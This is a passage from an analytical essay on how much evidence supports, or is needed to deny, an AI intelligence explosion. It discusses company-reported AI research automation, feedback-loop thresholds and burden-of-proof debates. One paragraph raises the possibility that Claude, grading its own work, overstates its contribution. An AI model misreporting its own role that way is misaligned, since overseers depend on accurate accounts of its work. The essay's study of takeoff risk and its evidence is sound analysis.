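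The writer Ramez Naam takes a more skeptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These results bear on self-improvement more directly than a general index does, because AI would have to take over tasks like these to improve itself. In the company documents that Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Naam's reading is good evidence that no strong feedback loop is running yet, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because scores on hard tasks can stay flat until models can finish them.

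### What AI companies report about themselves

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic says, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. Some of what they publish measures effort rather than results. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show what they discovered with them.

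Code is only slightly closer to a result. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can't review the code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the slowest step. This is the bottleneck Thorstad predicted, at least for now.

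Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026. It rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

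Both assisted progress and self-sustaining acceleration predict a rise like this, so it does little to distinguish them. It also doesn't measure the speed of research. If the shares represented working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast.

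In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If a takeoff were well under way at Anthropic, a doubling would be one of the first signs to expect. Its absence is fairly strong evidence that no takeoff has started there, but much weaker evidence about whether one will start once Claude leads most of the work.

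All these figures should be treated with caution, because the companies measure themselves and have a stake in the result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built its index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, having Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and having a separate Claude model assign the automation levels. Claude may also overstate its own contribution or misjudge how much a supervisor did. A constant bias would affect the 26% figure more than the rise from under 1%, since it should have inflated the February figure too.

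Evidence from a company with an interest in the result can deserve a large discount and still have some value. Suppose a company would publish an impressive automation figure 90% of the time if AI was speeding up its research, and 50% of the time if it wasn't. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Similar announcements from other companies add little, because they all want to impress the same investors and customers. A company that wants to avoid new rules also has a reason not to find a doubling, so skeptics should discount Anthropic's negative result too.

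The figures would be stronger evidence if outsiders checked them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its own employees'.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. In their model, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better software. The acceleration sustains itself if the three effects multiply to more than 1:

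(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last factor at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch's index rise with computing power. The middle factor then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

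To see what a point has added so far, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, the gain per point would be:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%

This is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. On these numbers, AI helps, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

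The threshold is no more certain than the survey, however. The paper lists another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The fourfold estimate would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey would not. So the answer could depend on how much engineers exaggerate their own productivity. On the other hand, OpenAI says the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

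An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 of those 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last four would have added about 17% each, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

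Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a takeoff either. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up and then stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt and think it is likely.

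They also separate narrow abilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve explosively at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as coding and parts of mathematics, while improving at an ordinary pace at everything else. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Such narrow improvement would be evidence for the feedback loop, but the singularity hypothesis requires AI that far exceeds people in general ability.

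### How much a paper by leading researchers adds

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared in September 2026. Its authors include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe recent progress as "rapid but largely steady" and accept that AI's contribution is not yet enough for an intelligence explosion. But they think newer systems are probably getting close and that governments should prepare.

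They calculate that if r stayed within the estimated range of 1.2 to 1.9 after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

They acknowledge many possible obstacles. They have no direct evidence on slow steps such as long training runs. For tasks that AI can't yet do, they have a theoretical model but no data on which tasks will stay hard. The data on computing power are also limited. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow along with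 the largest AI systems, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

The paper concludes that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence. As with Molly's watch, this consistency is weak support, because the evidence is also consistent with assisted progress. The paper also adds less new evidence than its list of authors might suggest. Its claim that AI is approaching the threshold cites Cunningham and colleagues, its automation figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its values of r come from estimates that advocates were already using. Anyone who has already counted those sources should give the paper itself only a little extra weight.

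The paper still has some value as expert judgement, since several of its authors see unpublished data at work. It supports the advocate's claim that a takeoff is likely enough to take seriously, and makes it harder to say that no serious expert has examined the question. It doesn't make or support a confident forecast.

### Results that would settle most of the matter

The most informative result would come from a company that stopped adding researchers and chips while its AI kept working, perhaps because electricity or money ran short or because it had agreed to slow down. Under either steady or assisted progress, its software would then improve more slowly. Suppose outside auditors found that its software efficiency grew threefold in the first year, sixfold in the next and twelvefold in the one after. If that result had a 50% chance with self-sustaining acceleration and a 2% chance without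 it, the likelihood ratio would be 25. These chances are guesses, but a ratio of 25 would raise even a prior of 0.4%, the lowest takeoff probability derived from Davidson's and Nielsen's numbers, to about 9%.

Companies could find out much sooner by running a randomised trial, giving some research teams the newest model and others an older one, and comparing how much research each team completes. This would replace the engineers' guesses with a measured gain per point of capability. If the gain stayed far above 15% for several generations of models, it would be hard to explain without strong feedback. If it stayed near 3%, advocates would have to explain why they expect it to rise.

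A similar trial could test whether computing power is a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. If teams with twice the AI labour made hardly any more progress with the same computing power, millions of AI researchers might add very little, and a rapid takeoff through software alone would be much less likely. It would cost even less to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, but this brings back the problem of self-reporting.

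Companies could provide some useful facts without an experiment, because they already know how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the cost of running these systems. Without it, outsiders can't work out how fast research effort is growing, so they can't work out the return to research either. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

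Strong evidence against a takeoff may also emerge over time. Suppose AI leads nearly all the research at the main companies for two years, and Epoch's index still rises by about 15 points a year. If that outcome had a 5% chance if a takeoff were coming and a 70% chance otherwise, someone who thought a takeoff was 10% likely should lower that estimate to below 1%.

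## Whether denying a takeoff also needs evidence, and whether the stakes matter

People who call themselves skeptics about a takeoff may suspend judgment, say that advocates haven't made their case, or say that a takeoff won't happen. Those who say it won't happen are making a prediction, and they need evidence for it just as advocates do for theirs.

### Doubt and denial

Marcello Truzzi, the sociologist who demanded "extraordinary proof" of paranormal claims in the 1970s, later complained that many critics acted as if they had nothing to prove themselves. In *On Pseudo-Skepticism*, Truzzi (1987) reserves the word "skeptic" for people who doubt a claim rather than deny it. They say that the claimant hasn't proved the claim, continue to use established science, and have no burden of proof. A critic who says the claim is false is also making a claim and has to support it. Truzzi calls critics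 who deny a claim but still call themselves skeptics "pseudo-skeptics".

For example, a critic of a telepathy experiment might discover that the subject had an opportunity to cheat. This makes the experiment much weaker evidence for telepathy, but it doesn't show that the subject cheated, let alone that telepathy doesn't exist. Truzzi makes an exception for subjects who have cheated before, because it is reasonable to conclude that they probably cheated again. He adds that a critic's own explanation can be extraordinary, such as the suggestion that a UFO was really a giant plasma.

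Thorstad both doubts and denies the growth claim. His criticism of Chalmers's Turing example weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. He also gives four reasons to expect slower growth. There he is arguing against the claim itself, and he accepts the burden of proof by citing data.

Truzzi's exemption for doubters suits telepathy better than forecasts. A physicist who doubts telepathy can keep using ordinary physics, which gives the right answer in almost every experiment whether or not telepathy exists. But a government that doubts a takeoff and carries on as usual is betting that none will come soon. The word "unproven" is also very vague. Someone who puts the probability of a takeoff at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can both truthfully call it unproven, but they should plan very differently. Someone who suspends judgment can refuse to give a probability,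 but they also can't call a takeoff improbable.

### Häggström's two hypotheses

Häggström (2017) accused two colleagues in Gothenburg, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, of denying without evidence. They had spent much of a seminar attacking his book *Here Be Dragons* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All three agreed that intelligence comes from physical processes and that evolution stopped well short of the best possible brain, so something far more intelligent than a person could exist. They disagreed about whether people could build it within a century or so. Häggström stated the disagreement as two hypotheses:

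- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard, and human technology won't attain it by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Apart from some vagueness, exactly one of these hypotheses is true. Häggström didn't think it obvious in advance which was more plausible, so he wanted both sides to give reasons. H2 is weaker than the singularity hypothesis, because superintelligence could arrive in 2095 after decades of gradual progress.

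Häggström thought that Dubhashi and Lappin put the whole burden of proof on H2 by misusing an idea from Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability a test of whether a theory is scientific. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Similarly, building a superintelligent machine would refute H1, and Häggström said his colleagues treated H1 as true until someone builds one. They dismissed everything short of that as "mere logical possibility". When he raised Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure to faster hardware, they mentioned one possible complication and considered the matter closed.

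Popper's point is about which observations would settle a question conclusively, and it doesn't make the falsifiable claim likely. A European in 1600 who had seen a thousand white swans had good evidence about European swans but very little about Australian ones.

Häggström then imagines an opponent with the opposite bias. This opponent argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some provable obstacle, such as a theorem showing that nobody could find a design except by blind search through an astronomical number of possibilities. He says everyone should accept H2 until someone produces the theorem. Häggström thinks this view is exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues' view.

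Some people argue roughly this way. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, predicts disaster from five "axioms", including that AI only gets better and that nobody can stop an AI more intelligent than people. It concludes that AI risk is the ordinary claim and that the belief in safe AI is the extremist one. A commenter answered that every rational person thinks their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would find their own claims extraordinary. The commenter also pointed out that steady improvement needn't continue forever or soon make AI more intelligent than people.

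### What Dubhashi and Lappin argued

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) made a better case in *Communications of the ACM* than Häggström's account of the seminar suggests. They argued that Moore's law describes hardware, will run into physical limits, and gives little basis for predicting how fast AI will improve. Most recent successes had been in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and had relied on large amounts of labelled training data, which are rarely available. Progress had come in spurts, and no algorithm was improving itself in the way Good imagined. On copying brains, they wrote that researchers had essentially mapped every connection in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006 and still understood little about how its simple brain works.

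These are real reasons, so the article does not simply treat H1 as true by default. But Dubhashi and Lappin conclude that the probability of a singularity is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", while also writing that a meaningful estimate is difficult to compute and that AI is too immature for credible risk assessment. Calling the probability "exceedingly small" is itself an assessment, so if nobody can assess the risk credibly, they should suspend judgment about it.

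Their evidence was mostly about the methods of the time, and some of it is now out of date. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them, which is at least a first step toward the loop that was missing in 2017. The forecast hasn't failed, since no singularity has occurred, but it needs newer evidence than the article gave.

They also claimed that most leading AI researchers shared their view. A reader of Häggström's post made a similar claim about every computer scientist he knew, and Häggström replied that surveys of the field showed no such agreement.

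Häggström's symmetry requires both sides to give reasons, but it doesn't imply that H1 and H2 are equally probable. Someone who says that a lottery ticket will lose owes a reason just as much as someone who says that it will win, but can give one by counting the tickets. How much evidence a denier needs therefore depends on the prior. Combining Davidson's and Nielsen's numbers gave a prior between 0.4% and 16% for a rapid takeoff and a transformed world this century. A skeptic who can defend 0.4% may say "under 1%" without further evidence, but to get down to 1%, a skeptic who starts from 16% needs evidence that is 19 times more probable without a takeoff than with one.

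### Whether precedent favors the skeptic

Ted Sanders, one of two subject experts in the skeptical group at a forecasting debate on AI risk, thinks the burdens are unequal. He points out in a forum comment that nobody has built AGI or superintelligence, no technology has been deadly enough to wipe out humanity, and no supply chain has been automated enough to sustain itself. Skeptics can point to this record, he writes, while people who expect an imminent break with it must explain why the future will be different. He suspects this is why worried people rely on long theoretical arguments. He is discussing the risk that AI kills everyone, but his argument applies to a takeoff too.

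The record is a good reason for a low prior, but it is easy to count more than once. Nobody has built superintelligence partly because nobody has built AGI, so these aren't two independent failures. The record is also much stronger evidence about the next few years than about the rest of the century. In a paper he helped write, Sanders put the chance of AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less at 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. Both forecasts start from the same record, and the second is about a hundred times higher because it allows 57 more years.

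Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also place a heavy burden on "transformationalists", their term for people who expect AI to transform society. They distinguish a strong version of this view, which treats the transformation as inevitable (Kurzweil), from a weak version, which treats it as likely (Bostrom). Weak skeptics are willing to make long-term forecasts about technology but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can make such forecasts usefully.

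According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who believes that AGI is coming soon must defend three claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil, who extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang.

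This objection is weaker against an advocate who claims only that a takeoff is likely enough to take seriously. If each of the three claims independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 34% chance that all of them were true. To bring that below 1%, a skeptic would have to argue each claim's chance down to about 21%, or show that one is close to zero. Good's argument also doesn't need every claim on the list. An AI could speed up AI research whether or not philosophers recognised it as intelligent, and a feedback loop could start even if technology as a whole had never grown exponentially.

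Fisher and Severini say that every position in the debate, including the skeptical ones, has to answer these questions about intelligence, time and growth. Their examples include wrong answers from both sides. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional, but it shows that a forecaster can be right that growth will level off and still be wrong about the level.

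### When a lack of evidence counts

In response to Häggström's post, Dubhashi said that simple arguments about self-improving AI ignore "where AI currently is". Häggström replied that such arguments are about what might follow a future breakthrough, possibly a distant one, not about current systems. Who is right depends on when the takeoff is predicted to happen.

A missing sign is evidence against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to see the sign if the claim were true. If a takeoff were two years away, AI would probably be speeding up AI research considerably by now. If it were thirty years away, there might be no sign yet. Suppose someone starts with the credences in the second column below and then learns that AI has not yet produced a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research.

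| | Credence before | Chance of no doubling so far | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff within two years | 5% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Takeoff in about thirty years | 15% | 97% | 15.5% |
| No takeoff | 80% | 98% | 83.4% |

The chances in the third column are guesses, but similar numbers give the same pattern. The probability of a near takeoff falls by almost four-fifths, and the probability of a distant one rises slightly because the near one has become less likely. So Dubhashi's remark is a good reply to someone who expects a takeoff very soon, but in 2017 it gave little reason to doubt H2, which still had 83 years left.

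The same reasoning limits how advocates can use favorable evidence. If the doubling had occurred, the person in the table would have raised their credence in a takeoff within two years from 5% to 66%. Anyone who would have updated that far has to accept that the absence of a doubling is evidence against such a takeoff. And, as one of Häggström's readers correctly pointed out, anyone who says that today's methods are irrelevant to a distant breakthrough can't also cite today's progress as evidence that the breakthrough is coming.

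Advocates also can't protect a forecast indefinitely by putting it far in the future. If a takeoff is forecast for thirty years from now, the lack of any acceleration after twenty-eight years would count heavily against the forecast.

### The particle collider

Somebody asked Dubhashi on Facebook whether H2 might deserve attention even if it was improbable, because so much was at stake. He replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN and destroy the world. Häggström objected that physicists had given strong arguments that this chance was small, whereas people who dismissed superintelligence had only a hunch.

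He was referring to Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, the analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that Ord and colleagues praised. Most of it assumes that any tiny black holes the collider made would not decay, and works out what a stable one would do. The answer depends on the distance below which gravity would behave as if space had extra dimensions. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is over about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have created similar black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, and these would have destroyed the stars. Yet astronomers see such stars that are a billion years old or more. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. At each uncertain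 step, the paper makes the assumption least favorable to its conclusion.

The collider's safety case met the burden of proof for denying a risk. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the collider needed more safety work. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

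Ord and colleagues had in mind the precedent of the Brookhaven collider, which had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, even if such disasters are common elsewhere. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with much more energy.

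Häggström was right that in 2017 AI skeptics had nothing comparable to Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes. Thorstad's arguments are now the nearest thing, but they can't support putting the odds of a takeoff at one in a million, because they rely on growth rates in other industries and have no equivalent of the evidence from old stars that have survived. It is reasonable to demand a paper like Giddings and Mangano's only from skeptics who claim to be as sure about AI as physicists are about black holes.

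Dubhashi also asked whether he had to compute the probability of every crazy scenario before saying that other things were more pressing. He clearly doesn't, since nobody has time to do that. He and Lappin thought automation was a far more pressing threat, because reports had estimated that it could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western economies within a few decades. But setting a question aside to work on something else doesn't show that the answer is no. Häggström noticed that in the same discussion Dubhashi demanded evidence for H2 beyond its logical possibility but offered none for H1.

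### Acting on a small probability

A skeptic can think that a takeoff is very unlikely and still support some precautions. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 units, and that a precaution would cut this risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. On average the precaution saves:

0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 unit

The precaution is therefore worth up to 1 unit. Raising the possible loss to 10,000 units would make it worth up to 10 units, but the loss would be no more likely, so the credence would stay at 1%.

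The arithmetic also supports research into unlikely dangers. Suppose that a stronger precaution costs 20 units and would halve the loss from a takeoff, saving 500 units. At a credence of 1% it saves only 5 units on average, so it isn't worth taking. But if a perfectly reliable test could show whether a takeoff was coming, people would pay for the precaution only when they needed it. They would save a net 480 units in one case out of a hundred, so the test would be worth up to 4.8 units. No real test would be perfect, but it can still be sensible to pay for a study that you expect to find nothing.

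The philosopher Huw Price goes further in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He cites fellow philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that a claim should face a heavier burden of proof when wrongly accepting it would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do so much harm, he wants an extremely strong case from anyone who says that people can set the risk from AI aside. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from AI that threatens the species.

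Price is right about decisions, but his argument doesn't show which precautions are worthwhile. A court can only convict or acquit, whereas governments can choose from many responses to AI, some far more demanding than others. In the example above, a precaution that means losing 0.1 units is worthwhile at any credence over 0.1%, but one that means losing 10 units needs a credence over 10%. The burden of proof should therefore be far lower for requiring companies to publish how they spend their research budgets than for stopping AI research altogether.

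### Pascal's mugger and invented numbers

If large stakes can make up for small probabilities, it may seem that anyone can justify anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion. The expected payoff is therefore 100 happy days, far more than the wallet is worth to him, so by his own rules he should hand it over. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour constructs a similar mugging from research on existential risk.

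Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, a hostile review of Häggström's book, accuses him of this kind of reasoning. It discusses his example of an American president who learns of a one in a million chance that somebody in Germany can set off a doomsday weapon, and who must decide whether to destroy Germany with nuclear bombs. If only people alive today count, bombing is clearly worse, because it would kill more than 80 million people for certain, while a one in a million chance of losing 8 billion is an expected 8,000 deaths. But if the future could hold 10^16 people, as in an argument of Bostrom's that the book describes, the expected loss is ten billion lives and the calculation favors bombing. Häggström rejects bombing in either case, because he thinks some acts are wrong whatever the expected number of deaths.

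Häggström denies that he is repeating Pascal's wager, partly because an unknown probability needn't be a low one. The reviewer replies that Pascal himself thought reason couldn't decide whether God exists. That is a fair point about Pascal, but a credence of 1% is still far higher than one in ten quadrillion. People insure their houses against fire, even though the chance of a fire in a given year is usually much lower than 1%. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with a low probability and high stakes, when the real puzzle is about probabilities that seem too small to care about.

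That puzzle has no agreed solution. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that we run into trouble whether we always act on such probabilities or ignore them. Ord and colleagues offer a partial answer for dangers with no proposed mechanism. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. A takeoff does have a proposed mechanism, so its risk doesn't cancel in this way. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That answer works as long as the case for acting rests on a probability of a percent or so, but it fails if an advocate responds to every reduction in the probability by adding more future people to the loss.

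The probabilities may also be worthless because they are made up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, calling the practice "pseudo-quantification". They accept that concrete evidence might come too late, but point out that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Price replies that rough expert judgements are all anyone has for many decisions, and that doing nothing is also a decision. But his reply doesn't make the estimates more reliable, and neither does multiplying them by 1,000.

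A government can deal with some of this by checking whether a precaution makes sense at every credence reasonable people hold. If their credences range from 0.01% to 5%, the precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth between 0.01 and 5 units. Everyone in that range should accept it at a price of 0.005 units, and nobody should at 10 units. At 1 unit, the choice depends on whose credence is right, so it makes practical sense to demand better evidence.

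Precautions can also backfire. Fisher and Severini worry that people who believe AGI is inevitable will do anything to build it first, so a public warning about a takeoff that was meant to slow the race might speed it up. If a precaution has a 60% chance of cutting a 1% risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the cut were certain.

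## Whether a critic must offer a rival theory

Some advocates want a critic to study the question and come up with something better, as well as giving reasons for doubt. Häggström demanded this of Sumpter in October 2013, during a four-day argument on Häggström's blog. Neither man claimed to know whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but they disagreed about which of them had more work to do.

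### The chariot and the half-marathon

Readers often told Häggström that he took futurist scenarios too seriously, so he invited Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala, to write a guest post against such scenarios. Sumpter asks the reader to imagine seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time, in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago. You predict that chariots will one day move without horses, cross the planet on tracks, fly, and drop bombs that destroy cities. Your neighbours call this nonsense and tell you to get on with the harvest. You then advance science by building a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops.

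Sumpter thinks the neighbours were right, even though the predictions came true. A passing chariot is a good reason to expect a four-wheeled waggon, but it gives almost no evidence about flying bombers. He calls a forecast "nonsense" if the available data can't support it, and he puts the intelligence explosion in this category. He thinks scientists should work on models they can test and revise, such as one that predicts whether a person-sized robot can walk for two minutes in a small gust of wind without falling over.

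He presents this as an application of Bayes' rule, but the rule doesn't support the word "nonsense". The waggon and the bomber aren't rival predictions, since both came true. The chariot was also about equally likely to roll past whichever was coming, so seeing it did little to favor either. The waggon was more probable after the sighting mainly because it was more probable before it. If the chariot is no evidence about bombers, a Mesopotamian who sees it should keep whatever credence in bombers they already had, even if that was low.

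The neighbours' advice was also good because nobody in Mesopotamia could have done anything useful about air raids 5,000 years in advance. Bringing in the harvest would have been sensible even if the forecast had been certain. One of Häggström's readers made a similar point about science, writing that scientists discourage grand theorising because there has rarely been any benefit in working out what a technology will do before the details are known. The reader thought AI might be an exception, because it could be too late to start thinking about control once a machine is more intelligent than people.

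Häggström took Sumpter to be making two claims, that the intelligence explosion isn't a scientific topic and that it is very unlikely. He thought Sumpter based the second claim on a comparison with easier projects like the walking robot. An explosion is many times harder to achieve, but it doesn't follow that it is many times less probable. His counterexample was the Gothenburg half-marathon, which he had finished in all 16 attempts. He put his chance of completing the first 500 metres of the next race at 99.5%, and all 21,097.5 metres at 97%.

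A reader called Anders M. found the example too easy, because a half-marathon is only the first 500 metres repeated about 42 times. He suggested rockets instead. In 1919 someone could have concluded that a trip to the moon was extremely improbable because Robert Goddard, the best rocket engineer of the day, had trouble making his rockets fly straight for ten metres. People landed there fifty years later. Anders M. claimed only that nobody in 1919 could have judged how likely the landing was, not that it had been likely. Rockets are a better comparison with AI because nobody had been to the moon, whereas Häggström had already finished the race many times.

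Sumpter made much the same point about the race. He had a model of running that was tested on Häggström and many other people, so he could predict the result over any distance. He had no such model of an intelligence explosion, and didn't know whether to base one on bioengineering, Moore's law or the programs that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Any model he could think of would contain many quantities he couldn't estimate, and only some of these models would predict an explosion. This is a strong answer, but it is a reason to have no firm opinion rather than to think an explosion unlikely.

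Häggström also denied that a forecast is unscientific just because nobody can test it directly. Nobody has tested whether a newborn baby would survive 30 minutes in a tank of fuming nitric acid, yet the answer follows from well-established chemistry and physiology. Sumpter replied that the acid example wouldn't deserve research funding either, because the outcome is too predictable. He had a point about funding, but the example shows that untestable forecasts can be very well supported. The strength of that support depends on the premises, and Häggström accepted that the premises of climate science are incomparably firmer than those about an intelligence explosion.

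### Where each gave ground

In the comments below Häggström's reply, Sumpter said he had never meant that an explosion was very unlikely, only that it made no sense to discuss it with the available data. He agreed that the topic lies on a spectrum and that some theories are more extreme, such as predictions that the world will end on a certain date. By "nonsense" he meant roughly what a research funder might mean when turning down a proposal with little empirical grounding.

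Häggström still thought Sumpter should "roll up his sleeves" and get to work. Sumpter answered that he would love to, but "there is nothing substantive to work on". When Häggström said there was data, Sumpter replied that "the onus is on you to provide the data". Häggström said "Fair enough" and admitted that research on the intelligence explosion was still very poor compared with more established sciences.

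He then asked what sort of data Sumpter wanted. He had already listed some that could inform a model, including Moore's law and the fact that intelligent life has evolved at least once. He knew of no data that conclusively showed an explosion to be possible and likely, so he called it an open problem. Sumpter said he was only asking for data to inform a model, but he thought the papers contained far too little for the amount of theory they built on it. He gave the example of Charles Darwin, who spent five years sailing round the world and talked to farmers about breeding before sketching his tree of life. Sumpter wrote that there was plenty of data on brains, genes and learning algorithms, and that if anyone needed to start using it, it was the people who claimed to do useful work on the intelligence explosion.

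They agreed to disagree. Häggström suspected that they differed over how much deduction a scientific argument may contain, and said he would allow more of it when a question was enormously important and he saw no better way to make progress. The question's importance is a good reason to keep working on it, but it doesn't make a long chain of deductions more reliable.

Sumpter was right that he didn't have to build a model of the intelligence explosion before criticising other people's. But "there is nothing substantive to work on" is also a claim, and he had little evidence for it. He admitted in his guest post that he hadn't completely reviewed the literature, and he also relied on an impression that computer science was "in crisis at its lack of progress", which looks wrong now. Häggström had pointed him to a specific question from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, about how large a return a machine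 gets from investing its intelligence in further improvement. Researchers have since used data on software progress to estimate the returns parameter r, which measures something very similar. Their estimates are imprecise, but they show that there was something substantive to work on.

### Four different demands

Someone who tells a critic to get to work may want the critic to read the arguments, say which premise fails, give a probability, or run a competing research programme. These demands differ enormously in cost, from an afternoon's reading to a whole career. What a critic owes depends on what the critic has said:

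| Demand | "I have other work to do" | "This argument fails" | "A takeoff is improbable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the arguments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Say which premise fails | No | Yes | Yes, or give evidence that outweighs the argument |
| Give a probability | No | No | Yes, at least roughly |
| Run a competing research programme | No | No | No |

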